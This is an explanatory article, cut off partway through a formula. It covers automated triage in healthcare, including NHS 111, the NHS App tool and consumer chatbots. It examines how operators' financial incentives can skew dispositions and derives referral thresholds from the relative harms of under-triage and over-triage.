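# Automated triage in healthcare: accuracy, bias, escalation and whose interests it serves

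## What automated triage decides and where patients meet it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and deciding where to send them. Nurses, receptionists and ambulance call-takers have long done this using judgment and written protocols. Automated triage gives some or all of that work to software, such as a symptom checker on a website, a chatbot, the program behind a telephone helpline, or a model that ranks the people waiting in an emergency department.

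Triage differs from diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for evaluating such tools in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), describes triage at first contact as mostly working out what the patient is asking for and which service should deal with it. The resulting recommendation is called a disposition. NHS England's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process* defines a disposition as a level of care and a time frame, such as the emergency department within the hour or a family doctor within three days.

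### One patient, four systems

Suppose a 58-year-old man has felt tightness across his chest for an hour, since he carried some shopping upstairs. He may have a strained muscle or acid reflux, or he may be having a heart attack and need an ambulance now.

If the man is having a heart attack and a system tells him to book a routine appointment, the system has under-triaged him, meaning it recommended less urgent care than he needed. If he has pulled a muscle and the system sends him to the emergency department, that looks like over-triage, the opposite error. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how well chatbots triage, cites research that links crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so over-triage can also harm other patients. Whether sending him to hospital for a pulled muscle counts as an error depends on the reference standard, the answer that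 a tester treats as correct. A panel of physicians who knew only what he had reported would probably send him to hospital too, but a tester who scored the advice against his final diagnosis would mark it wrong.

A patient might start with a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT. He types that his chest feels tight and gets a few paragraphs back. If he then adds that the pain has spread to his left arm, the chatbot should escalate, which means moving a patient to more urgent care or to a human clinician when danger signs appear. The chatbot can only escalate by displaying a message, so he still has to call for help himself.

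He could instead open the NHS App, where a new AI triage tool adapts its questions to his answers. The tool is due to reach all users by April 2028. It may ask for photos, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), and it writes a summary for clinicians. It then either directs him to a service or gives staff the information they need to prioritise him, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

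He might instead ring NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent but not obviously life-threatening problems. A health adviser without clinical training reads him questions from a screen. The adviser can escalate by dispatching an ambulance or passing the call to a clinician.

If he goes straight to an emergency department, triage determines how long he waits, not whether he may come in. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 means the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. A nurse would normally put possible heart trouble at level 2. For stable patients, the choice among levels 3 to 5 depends largely on how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, the nurse expects them to use. Software can suggest a level to the nurse, or flag a patient in the waiting room whose urgency the nurse has underestimated.

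### How the software reaches a recommendation

The oldest of the main designs is the fixed question tree, and NHS 111 is the largest example in England. In its software, NHS Pathways, each answer determines the next question. NHS England's *How it works* describes an opening module that covers consciousness, breathing, choking, fitting and a few serious conditions, such as heart attack, that callers often identify correctly themselves. A sufficiently alarming answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questions. The module rules out only some life-threatening conditions, so later questions check for others.

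The adviser next sees a map of the body, matched to the caller's age and gender, and picks a pathway based on the main or worst symptom. Questions about the most serious possibilities still come first, so a long call generally means a milder problem. The questions continue until they reach a disposition, the call ends early, or a clinician takes over. Only trained clinicians can open the last module, which they use to check an adviser's assessment or to continue one that has become too complicated.

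The online version runs on the same algorithm without the adviser. On the telephone, an adviser who cannot identify a single worst symptom should seek clinical advice, but the NHS guide to 111 online tells users with several symptoms to pick the one that bothers them most, from about 120 topics. A man with a tight chest who is more bothered by his dizziness therefore starts on a different branch, where later questions have to check for a heart problem.

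A question tree is relatively easy to evaluate because the same answers always lead to the same disposition, and an auditor can trace any disposition back to the answers behind it.

Statistical models work from records instead of from rules that clinicians wrote. Developers collect past visits, each with what staff knew on arrival (age, pulse, blood pressure, main complaint) and with something that happened later, such as admission to intensive care. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest versions, the estimated probability of the outcome is

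p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where the x's are the patient's details and the b's are the weights. More elaborate models replace the sum in the exponent with something more flexible, but they are used in the same way: details go in, a probability comes out, and the system compares it with a threshold. Say the model puts the man's probability of serious illness at 8%. With a threshold of 5% he moves up the queue, and with a threshold of 10% he waits. The model's estimate is identical in both cases. Somebody chose the threshold.

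Someone also chose the outcome the model is trained to predict. A model trained on intensive care admissions predicts who will get an intensive care bed, which depends on how ill patients are and on how many beds are free. If the outcome is instead the ESI level that nurses assigned, the model reproduces the nurses' habits, both good and bad.

Large language models (LLMs), the basis of current health chatbots, have no decision tree and usually no explicit threshold. They compose each reply one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further towards answers that reviewers prefer, and what they treat as urgent depends on both stages. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. The company turns their feedback into scoring guides,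 which cover whether a response escalates appropriately and seeks missing context.

The patient can describe the problem in ordinary words and mention two symptoms at once, but the reply may not contain one clear disposition. Hua and colleagues show an answer to a user who wrote only that they felt dizzy. It began with advice to sit down and sip water, then listed many signs that would justify an emergency call, and ended with questions for the user. Each part is medically defensible, but a dizzy person has to work out which part applies now. Hua and colleagues therefore sort replies into four actions, adding "ask for more information" to self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care.

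Many products mix these designs. An LLM can take the history in conversation while a fixed decision tree chooses the disposition, or a hard rule can override the LLM's output when certain words appear together. In general practice, according to Shaw and colleagues, the newer systems often combine machine learning with clinical rules, and they draw on the patient's request, the medical record and the capacity of the service. Using capacity only to choose which clinic the man is offered helps him, but if it also affects how urgent his case appears, the system will rate the same chest pain as less urgent when the service is busy.

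### Advice, queues and bookings

A gatekeeper is a person or system whose decision controls access to further care. Automated triage systems differ widely in how much of this control they have, and a system's design does not determine it. The same question tree could be used to give patients optional advice or to decide whether they can get further care.

A consumer chatbot only advises. OpenAI says ChatGPT's health features are meant to support professional care, not replace it, and the man with chest tightness can ignore the reply and call an ambulance. When software sorts a queue for staff, as emergency department models do and the NHS App tool sometimes does, the patient may never see the recommendation or have a chance to question it. He experiences an error as a long wait. Staff can overrule the ranking if they look at his case in time.

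NHS 111 advisers can also book appointments. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports that 3.7 million callers received an appointment in the year to March 2026, about 21% of all final dispositions. These included 1.35 million bookings with general practices and 280,000 time slots in major emergency departments. After the disposition is chosen, a separate directory lists the nearest services suited to the caller's clinical need, according to *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action*, a page from HUC, one of the companies that run the line. A buyer or auditor therefore has two things to examine, the urgency that the tree assigns and the options that the directory offers.

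A triage system that can book care can also withhold it. Users of 111 online may be offered a callback from a nurse, depending on their answers, but according to the NHS guide they cannot request one. In England they can still walk into an emergency department or call 999, so the refusal is not final. It would matter more if an insurer paid only for visits that its own software had approved.

The amount of human review also varies. Shaw and colleagues report that people still review the final decisions of AI triage tools in the NHS, and that software which routes patients and allocates appointments with almost no human involvement is not yet widespread. On the 111 line, clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls. Advisers without clinical training handled the other 55% using the question tree.

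A tool's formal power is also a poor guide to how it affects people with few alternatives. When KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled adults who had used AI for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason. For someone in that position, a chatbot's advice that a problem can wait has the same effect as being refused care, even though the chatbot's maker calls it information. Barriers can also arise without any recommendation. Shaw and colleagues mention online forms that time out before a slow typist has finished.

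### How many people use them

The KFF poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, which Hua and colleagues also cite, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Much of that use is not triage, because people also look up conditions or want a lab result explained. The figure closest to triage is the 16% of all adults who had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. Among those who had used it for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest had no reason to do so, so they cannot all be counted as people whom a chatbot kept away from care.

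Use of AI for health information is growing quickly. In a larger poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used it at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* gives the number of people who brought health questions to ChatGPT each week as 230 million in January 2026, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more than 300 million in July.

It is harder to say how many of those questions concern a symptom the user has now. Gizmodo's *More than 40 million people use ChatGPT daily for healthcare advice*, drawing on an OpenAI report, reports that more than half of users check or explore symptoms. A study of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, summarised by Hua and colleagues, found that nearly one in five dealt with the user's own symptoms or condition. It also found that questions about personal symptoms became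 more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of conversations, so they may both be right. Even a fifth of OpenAI's total would be 60 million people a week, compared with about 380,000 calls a week to NHS 111.

Each of those calls has greater consequences. Of the 17.6 million final dispositions NHS England recorded for 2025/26, 12% led to an ambulance, 7% sent the caller to a major emergency department, 43% pointed to primary care and 9% recommended self-care. The App tool is still small, but NHS England's *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion* reports that three in four people in England have the app and 27% of the population use it every month.

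### Mistake or another aim

Suppose one of these systems tells the man to take an antacid and see how he feels tomorrow, but he is having a heart attack. Anyone responsible for the system needs to know whether such poor advice results from an error or from a system that serves an aim other than the patient's good.

The system may be mistaken because the tree lacked a question, the records contained few patients like him, or the LLM gave too much weight to the word "shopping". Or it may have worked as its operator intended. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system and sets its aims, whether a health service, a hospital, an insurer or a technology company. An operator that pays for every emergency visit has a reason to want fewer of them. Misalignment here means a systematic departure from the patient's interests that comes from what the system was built, tuned or funded to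 achieve. The two problems need different remedies, because better data will help a mistaken system but make a misaligned one more efficient at pursuing the wrong aim.

Accuracy, the share of recommendations that match the reference standard, does not distinguish missed emergencies from needless hospital referrals. For example, if 100 of 1,000 callers with chest tightness need emergency care, one system might miss 10 of them and send 90 other callers to hospital needlessly, while another might miss 90 and send only 10 needlessly. Both would be 90% accurate, as would a system that told every caller to rest at home.

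Counting under-triage and over-triage separately shows that difference, but the direction of the errors doesn't show their cause. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111 may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited, and a patient might well want it to. A hospital that earns money from each visit could also over-triage to increase its income, and a badly worded question could cause over-triage that benefits nobody. Causes can also be mixed, and probably often are, as when an honest mistake saves the operator money and so nobody hurries to correct it.

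The reference standard used to test a triage system can completely hide a fault in it. Operators often tune a system to a proxy objective, a measurable target such as cost or queue length that stands in for the patient's welfare. If a hospital has for years admitted uninsured patients less readily than insured ones with the same symptoms, a model fitted to its admissions will rank an uninsured man with chest tightness low, and a tester who scores the model against those admissions will mark the ranking correct. To detect the fault, the tester needs a standard that the hospital's past decisions did not shape, and needs to know what the hospital wanted the model to do.

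## Finding out what the operator wants the system to achieve

Operators rarely publish what they want from a triage system beyond better and faster care. It is easier to find out how they earn their money, and from that an evaluator can work out which mistakes would cost them money and which would save them money. The evaluator can use this to decide where to look first, but a financial motive does not prove that anyone acted on it.

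### What each operator gains from a visit

A tax-funded service such as the NHS works within a budget fixed in advance. It earns nothing from an extra visit, so it saves money when patients use less care or cheaper care, such as a pharmacy instead of a general practitioner (GP, a family doctor). In March 2026, NHS England's digital products director, Liz Clow, argued that the NHS needed AI triage in its app because demand was "here to stay" and the NHS lacked the money to meet it in the old ways, according to *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*, a report in Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

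The same taxpayers also pay when triage goes wrong. If the app sends the man with the tight chest home and he has a heart attack, the NHS pays for the ambulance, intensive care and rehabilitation. These costs should discourage unsafe savings, but separate bodies hold separate budgets. A general practice that receives a fixed annual sum for each registered patient, for example, does not pay for the ambulance. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute that wants an AI navigation assistant for every citizen, describes a similar problem with England's 111 and 999 telephone lines. The two services are commissioned differently, and the institute has heard anecdotally that this can encourage 111 to push difficult patients towards 999. An evaluator therefore needs to know whose budget covers the tool's mistakes, as well as whose budget covers the tool.

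A fee-for-service hospital charges for each visit, test and procedure, so it gains from more care, provided the care happens at its own sites and somebody will pay the bill. If the symptom checker on its website sends a man with a pulled muscle to its emergency department, the hospital earns revenue. But when the beds are full, he takes a place that a better-paying patient could have had, so a busy hospital may want fewer minor cases and more profitable ones. Its over-triage rate could then look ordinary overall even if most of the over-triaged patients were well insured.

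An insurer collects premiums before it pays for care, so every visit reduces what it keeps. The same is largely true of a capitated provider, which receives a fixed sum per patient to cover an agreed range of care. The Tony Blair Institute cites a trial of the symptom checker Healthily with a UK insurer that produced 25% fewer GP bookings and a 50% shift to "more appropriate service allocation". The insurer saves money when there are fewer bookings, whether or not the allocation was more appropriate.

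Insurers and capitated providers profit from catching illness early only if the patient is still with them when the savings come. A missed heart attack becomes expensive within hours, but a missed slow-growing cancer may become expensive years later, after the patient has moved to another insurer. An insurer could therefore have good reason to triage chest pain accurately but less reason to do so for a persistent cough. An evaluator who tested only emergencies would not notice this difference.

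### Advertising, subscriptions and clinics behind consumer chatbots

A consumer technology company usually has no care budget to protect. It makes money from advertisers, subscribers, or its own sales of care and products.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers, would be labelled and visually separate from them, and would not appear near health topics. It matches ads to the subject of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

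OpenAI kept its promise about health for about two months. In April it stopped blocking ads near medical advice by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, which counted four changes to the advertising rules in five months. Under the 20 November version of its *Ad policies* (2026), OpenAI may approve US advertisers case by case in categories that include health insurance, medical testing, hospitals and urgent care. It still keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, but a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily keep them out.

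The man who describes his chest tightness ought to fall under that exclusion, but he might not if he has the same pain and asks only which urgent care centres near him are open now. Search Engine Journal also reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in July. This means that people shopping for healthcare are already a source of advertising income. The figure is not evidence that ads appear beside people's accounts of their symptoms, because the prompts were commercial and SE Ranking did not publish them.

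Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that WebMD Ignite, which markets hospitals' services, has worked with OpenAI on an advertising offer for US health systems. The offer includes strategy for service lines, the specialties such as cardiology or orthopaedics that a hospital promotes and accounts for separately. A fee-for-service hospital, which has an interest in more visits, can now reach patients more directly by advertising through a chatbot it does not run.

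OpenAI promises that ads don't change its chatbot's answers. That promise can and should be tested, because in an experiment described by Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of AI responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. An ad can also steer a patient without changing the answer. If the chatbot advises patients to see someone today and an urgent care chain has bought the ad space below, some of them will go to that chain.

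The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links OpenAI's move into advertising with internal forecasts, obtained by The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Anyone relying on an advertising policy should keep a dated copy in case it changes.

Subscriptions create a different interest, because the company gains when users keep coming back. A long reply that ends with a question keeps the conversation going, while one that tells someone to call an ambulance ends it. The question may be medically useful, and the company may never have considered its effect on how long users stay. To find out, an evaluator would have to see which measures the company's teams use to choose between versions of a model. If time spent in conversation is one of them, it should not count for health questions.

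Some companies own both the assistant and the clinic. In March 2026 Amazon opened its assistant, Health AI, to customers outside One Medical, the primary care chain it owns. Health AI answers health questions and can connect users with a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person. It helps users renew prescriptions through Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy they choose, and recommends products from Amazon's shop when asked. It also helps One Medical members choose between care settings, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Eligible members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, get up to five free message consultations as an introductory offer. After that a consultation costs $29, or the customer can join One Medical for $199 a year, or $99 with Prime.

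Amazon therefore gains when people use more of the kind of care One Medical sells, and earns little or nothing when Health AI tells someone to rest or go to the nearest emergency department. The free consultations cover at least 30 conditions, including acid reflux. If Health AI mistook the man's chest pain for reflux, it could offer to let him message a clinician, who might or might not catch the mistake.

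Amazon's safeguards include sending users to a human clinician whenever Health AI is uncertain. Either medical caution or a wish to sell consultations could explain that design, so the number of referrals can't show which motive prevailed. It would be more informative to count how many of the uncertain cases went to One Medical and how many went to the patient's own doctor. Amazon also reports that it tested Health AI on a wide range of synthetic conversations and required it to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions before launch. This is some reassurance about conditions such as heart attacks, but less about conditions such as sore throats, where an unnecessary consultation is safe but costs the patient $29.

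### Babylon and GP at Hand

The London company Babylon combined a triage tool with a clinic several years before Amazon did. Its service, GP at Hand, opened in 2017 through an NHS practice in Fulham. Patients got an app with a symptom checker and could often see a GP by video within hours. To join, they had to leave their existing practice, and the NHS then paid the Fulham practice the annual sum for their care. Tens of thousands joined, most of them young adults. Other GPs objected that Babylon was taking the patients who cost less to treat and leaving them the rest. The NHS adjusts its payments for age and sex, which only partly removes that advantage.

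Under this arrangement, Babylon gained whenever the symptom checker settled a question that would otherwise have taken a GP's time, and it did not pay when a patient went to hospital. In the United States, it later took on contracts that made it responsible for the full medical costs of many members, including hospital visits. The company therefore had a financial reason to prevent hospital visits in the United States but not in Britain. A buyer who examined only the software would have missed this difference. Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion and collapsed in 2023. Another company bought the British business, so the patients' symptom checker and their GP practice changed hands together.

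### Where an aim enters the system

These motives affect patients only once somebody builds them into the system. That can happen in only a few places, and each leaves some written trace.

One clue to what the operator wants is the outcome that developers train the model to predict. If they choose cost, the model ranks patients by expense, which is how a widely used American algorithm came to underrate the needs of Black patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019. If they want to predict which patients a hospital can safely send home, and count every patient who does not return within a week as a success, the successes will include people who went to a different hospital or died at home. An LLM has no single predicted outcome, so the equivalent evidence is the guides that reviewers used to score its answers and the standing instructions that the operator gives it before each conversation.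 A single line in those instructions could tell the model to suggest the operator's own clinic.

The referral threshold can also show what the operator wants the system to achieve. A team can calculate it from the harm that each kind of error does, or choose it to produce the number of referrals the budget allows. An evaluator should ask who set the threshold and why they last changed it, especially if they did so just before the end of the financial year.

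The list of care options a system can recommend matters even when the system judges urgency perfectly. NHS England says the NHS App tool can send people to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, the emergency department, a community service or self-care. Amazon's Health AI connects people to One Medical, which works with partner hospital systems such as Rush and Cleveland Clinic when patients need a specialist. If a cheaper clinic nearby is not on the list, the system will not recommend it. The Tony Blair Institute says the NHS's directory consists largely of statutory services and leaves out useful community and digital ones. One way to check a system's list is to ask a good local doctor where they would send people with twenty ordinary problems, then count how many of those places the system can recommend.

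Appointment capacity is harder to judge, because using it is often legitimate. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) treats service capacity as a normal part of triage in general practice, alongside symptoms and clinical risk. Someone has to decide who gets the last appointment of the day, but using capacity becomes a problem when it affects the urgency rating itself.

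Suppose a practice has 20 urgent requests and 12 appointments left. If the system rates urgency first and allocates appointments afterwards, its records will show 20 urgent patients, of whom eight waited too long. If it lets the number of appointments influence the urgency rating, they may show 12 urgent patients, all seen on time. The same eight people missed out on an appointment, but nobody reading the second set of records would know. Capacity can also affect triage without any algorithm. The Tony Blair Institute reports that some practices switch off their triage functions when demand overwhelms them, and some take their online forms down outside working hours.

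The targets in the contract also indicate what the operator wants. The results that the institute collects from suppliers suggest what appeals to buyers. In the United States, Ada directed 40% of patients to less urgent care. One evaluation of Infermedica found a third fewer emergency department recommendations for callers with flu symptoms, and the institute credits Mediktor with a 54% reduction in doctor visits. These figures measure avoided visits and do not show whether the people who stayed away were well. In South Africa, appropriate care-seeking rose by 140% after the MomConnect service for mothers added Ada's symptom checker, a result closer to what a patient would want to know.

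In a study of Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which NHS practices use to allocate appointments, the institute reports that waits fell from 11 days to three and urgent same-day requests fell from 62% to 19%. Patients would welcome shorter waits, but the fall in urgent requests could have two explanations. People with minor problems may have been happy to take a slot later in the week once they could choose one. This is plausible, since Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) reports that patients who need an appointment see 61 slots on average. Or the system may have stopped recognising some urgent cases. A supplier whose contract gives it a share of the savings from avoided appointments would profit in either case, even if the practice wanted only the first. The institute suggests that the government consider paying suppliers by outcome, but whether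 that would help patients depends on which outcome the contract specifies.

### What the NHS App pilot measured

In July 2026, NHS England announced two results from the first trial of its AI triage tool, at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients and four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patient satisfaction held steady. NHS England called the trial a success. It plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and to all users of the app by April 2028. According to HTN, the first of these expansions will be in London.

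The 29% measures telephone traffic and the other two numbers measure reach, so none of them describes anybody's health. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* helps explain the choice of measure. It points out that the governing party's 2024 manifesto promised to end the "8am scramble", the daily rush to phone for a same-day appointment. A shorter phone queue is direct evidence of progress on that promise.

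The shorter phone queue is much weaker evidence on whether patients got the right care. Suppose 100 people used to be queuing at eight in the morning and now 71 are. Each of the other 29 may have got help sooner through the app, waited until the afternoon for someone to read what they wrote, or given up because they couldn't finish the form. In all three cases the 71 people still on the phone get through faster, which is a real benefit, especially to those who cannot use an app. NHS England has said that patients can still contact their practice in the traditional ways. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

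Steady patient satisfaction does not show that the tool triages correctly, because a patient wrongly sent to a pharmacy may be content with the service until the illness gets worse.

NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, did claim that the tool would benefit patients, by letting clinicians make sure that those most in need of a GP appointment could get one sooner. The practice could check this by comparing how long its most urgent patients waited before and after the tool arrived. A clinician would need to judge urgency from the original requests, without seeing the tool's rating. The work would take a few weeks, and the result would be more useful to a buyer than the phone figure.

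According to HTN, a clinician in the pilot reviewed the tool's summary before the practice contacted the patient by phone or text message. Ragu Rajan, a GP at Wealden Ridge, said the tool had given doctors back the time to use their judgement and had not replaced it. But NHS England also describes a tool that can direct patients to a service itself. If the national version does that without a clinician checking first, we will learn little about its safety from the Sussex results.

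In June 2025, before the pilot reported, the RCGP, the professional body for GPs, said that AI in the app could be useful, but that any use of it to aid diagnosis had to be evidence-based and rigorously evaluated before patients got it. Evidence from one practice's phone queue falls well short of that. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, opposed rules that opened practices to unlimited online requests. In *GPs in England give Health Secretary 48 hours to avoid dispute* (2025), it argued that reviewing those requests would take time away from routine appointments, and it entered a formal dispute with the government on 1 October 2025. Its complaint bears on the 29%, although it did not concern the AI tool, because a practice can shorten its phone queue by building up an online one. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, online requests to practices in England had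 reached a peak of 8.3 million a month by that October, up from about 2.7 million two years earlier. A tool that reliably picked out the urgent requests would meet part of the BMA's objection.

In *Technology must not replace the 'empathy and understanding' of doctors* (2026), Steve Taylor of the Doctors' Association UK, a campaigning group, accused the government of using the app to do things cheaply while failing to invest in general practice. Taylor and Clow agree that the NHS wants the tool to save money, but disagree about whether that is a good enough reason.

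The public is divided. In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, 49% said they would use the feature. Pulse reports that, in the charity's polling, seven in ten people preferred to have a human check AI outputs, even if that took longer. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation of AI triage in the NHS by the end of January 2027. It draws on interviews, workshops and a literature review, and should explain how practices use these tools and who finds them hard to use. It will not measure whether the tools reduce harm to patients, which may be the evidence a buyer most needs.

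### Whether shorter queues help the sickest

An operator that cares only about shortening the queue may still do a lot of good. The Tony Blair Institute cites a 2024 estimate by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that about 300 deaths a week were associated with long waits in emergency departments. The institute, which advocates AI navigation, also projects that the technology could free 29 million GP appointments a year. The association doesn't prove that long waits caused the deaths, but it is reasonable to expect shorter waits to reduce harm.

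A practice might have 40 same-day appointments and 100 requests, ten of them urgent. If it serves whoever gets through first, and urgent patients get through no faster than others, about four of the ten will get an appointment. If a triage tool instead sends 60 patients to pharmacies or self-care, including one urgent patient by mistake, the practice can see the other 40, nine of whom are urgent. The tool has made a dangerous error, but urgent patients as a group are still far better off.

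But some patients may lose while others gain. Suppose two of the ten urgent patients speak little English and the tool misreads both their requests. The practice now sees eight urgent patients, twice as many as before, but those two have gone from a 40% chance of an appointment to none. If this happens every day, the average will still look excellent. Shaw and colleagues note that the benefits of digital access have not been evenly distributed, and Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review in which younger, richer and more educated people made more use of online consultations. The old phone race was hardly fair either, because it favoured people who were free to redial at eight in the morning.

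The freed time may also not go to patients. Shaw and colleagues warn of "false savings", where a digital system saves effort at one step and adds it at another. For example, a patient whom the tool sent to a pharmacy may come back two days later and use an appointment anyway. The Tony Blair Institute argues that better navigation will both shorten waits and reduce the need for more clinical staff, but even when the saving is real, each freed appointment can do only one of these. If the operator uses the saving to hire fewer doctors, waits will lengthen again.

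An evaluator needs to know how the operator ranks its aims when they conflict. Specialists frame this question differently, as a 2026 exchange in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* shows. Alamoudi and colleagues began the exchange in March by criticising the evidence. Of 22 published studies of AI-supported triage, 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three, in primary care, used written cases or interviews rather than data from real patients in routine general practice. Few studies reported results by age, ethnicity, language or income. Alamoudi and colleagues want operators to report such results and to set limits in advance. For example, a gap of more than 5% between groups in sensitivity (the share of patients needing urgent care whom the system correctly identifies) would trigger a review and a correction.

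Liaw (2026), in *Maturity, Safety, and Equity of AI-Enabled Systems and Triage*, called this commendable but too narrow. Liaw, a professor of general practice in Sydney, argued that equity must be treated as part of the "Quintuple Aim", a set of goals for health systems that also includes cost-effective care, patient satisfaction and staff well-being. He argued that AI triage should improve all of them at once. He also wanted more open-source tools that health services can share, partly because competing proprietary systems often cannot exchange data.

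The two positions often lead to the same verdict. Both would rule out a tool that saved money by missing more emergencies among people with poor English. They lead to different verdicts on a tool that narrows the gap between groups but costs more to run, perhaps because it offers an interpreter. Such a tool would satisfy the limit that Alamoudi and colleagues propose, but its cost would count against it under Liaw's standard. Liaw is right that a health service cannot ignore cost, since money spent on triage is not available for treatment. But an instruction to improve everything at once gives no guidance when that is impossible, and it lets the operator quietly decide which aim to sacrifice. A numerical limit has the practical advantage that an outsider can see when the operator has broken it.

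### Documents to request

Patients can read advertising policies, price lists and press releases for themselves. Buyers, regulators and auditors are in a position to ask for more:

- The contract with the supplier, including every bonus and penalty. Payments for avoided visits, or a share of savings, reward under-triage.
- The business case that persuaded the operator to buy or build the system. Check which benefits it puts a price on, and whether it puts any price on missed illness.
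- A description of the outcome that developers trained the model to predict and the records they used. For an LLM, ask for the scoring guides and the standing instructions, with earlier versions.
- A log of threshold changes, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved each one.
- The full list of dispositions and the directory of services behind it, showing who owns each destination and what determines the order in which patients see them.
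- A technical description of where appointment capacity enters the calculation, with sample records that store each patient's urgency separately from the slot they received.
- A list of payments between the operator and any clinic, pharmacy, insurer or advertiser that patients may reach through the system.
- The figures that managers review each month and the targets that affect anyone's pay.
- The complete pilot results: how many people started and finished, what happened to phone and online demand, how long urgent patients waited, and how many patients in each group the system under-triaged.
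- Any written statement of which aim takes priority when cost, speed, safety and equity conflict. If there is none, ask the person who sets the threshold, and write down the answer.

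## Setting the balance between missed emergencies and needless referrals

Lowering a triage system's threshold for referral catches more emergencies but also sends more people to hospital needlessly. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, knowingly or not, how many needless referrals to accept for each emergency caught.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the man with the tight chest needs emergency care. Let U be the harm of missing an emergency and O the harm of a needless referral, measured in the same unit. If the system keeps him at home, the expected harm is p × U. If it sends him to hospital, the expected harm is (1 − p) × O. Sending him does less harm when

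p × U > (1 − p) × O

which rearranges to

p > O / (O + U)

The threshold, the risk above which the system should refer a patient, depends only on the ratio of the harm of a missed emergency (U) to the harm of a needless referral (O). If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so a man with an 8% risk should go to hospital. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the system would tell someone with a 40% chance of an emergency to stay at home.

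U includes only the harm that prompt care would have prevented. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold. A delay of a few hours can do great damage in a heart attack but little in many other serious illnesses, so one system can reasonably use different thresholds for different complaints.

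This reasoning owes much to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derives two thresholds for treatment because a doctor can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. In triage, a few more questions or a quick call from a nurse can serve as the test. A system that can only recommend home or hospital must decide every case with a single threshold, and will make more errors of both kinds than one that can also call on a good nurse.

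An auditor who knows a system's threshold can also use the formula in reverse to work out the ratio it implies, even if the operator never wrote one down. A system that refers patients only above a threshold t behaves as if a missed emergency were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless referral, which is nine times as bad at a threshold of 10% and 19 times as bad at 5%.

The calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the people it scores at 10% have an emergency. If the true figure is one in fifty, the system refers people much more readily than its threshold suggests, as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a needless referral. An auditor should therefore find out what happened to patients who scored close to the threshold.

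### Two systems and 10,000 users

Alongside sensitivity, the share of emergencies that a system refers, evaluators report specificity, the share of people without an emergency whom it correctly does not refer. Suppose that 10,000 people use a symptom checker and 200 of them have an emergency. The operator can choose between two versions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
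| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Emergencies caught | 180 | 160 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 40 |
| Needless referrals | 980 | 490 |

B is more accurate than A, at 94.7% against 90%, but it misses twice as many emergencies. B makes 490 fewer needless referrals and misses 20 more emergencies, so it avoids 24.5 needless referrals for each extra miss. A is therefore the better choice only if a missed emergency is more than 24.5 times as bad as a needless referral.

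Net benefit puts this comparison into a single number. Vickers and colleagues give the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

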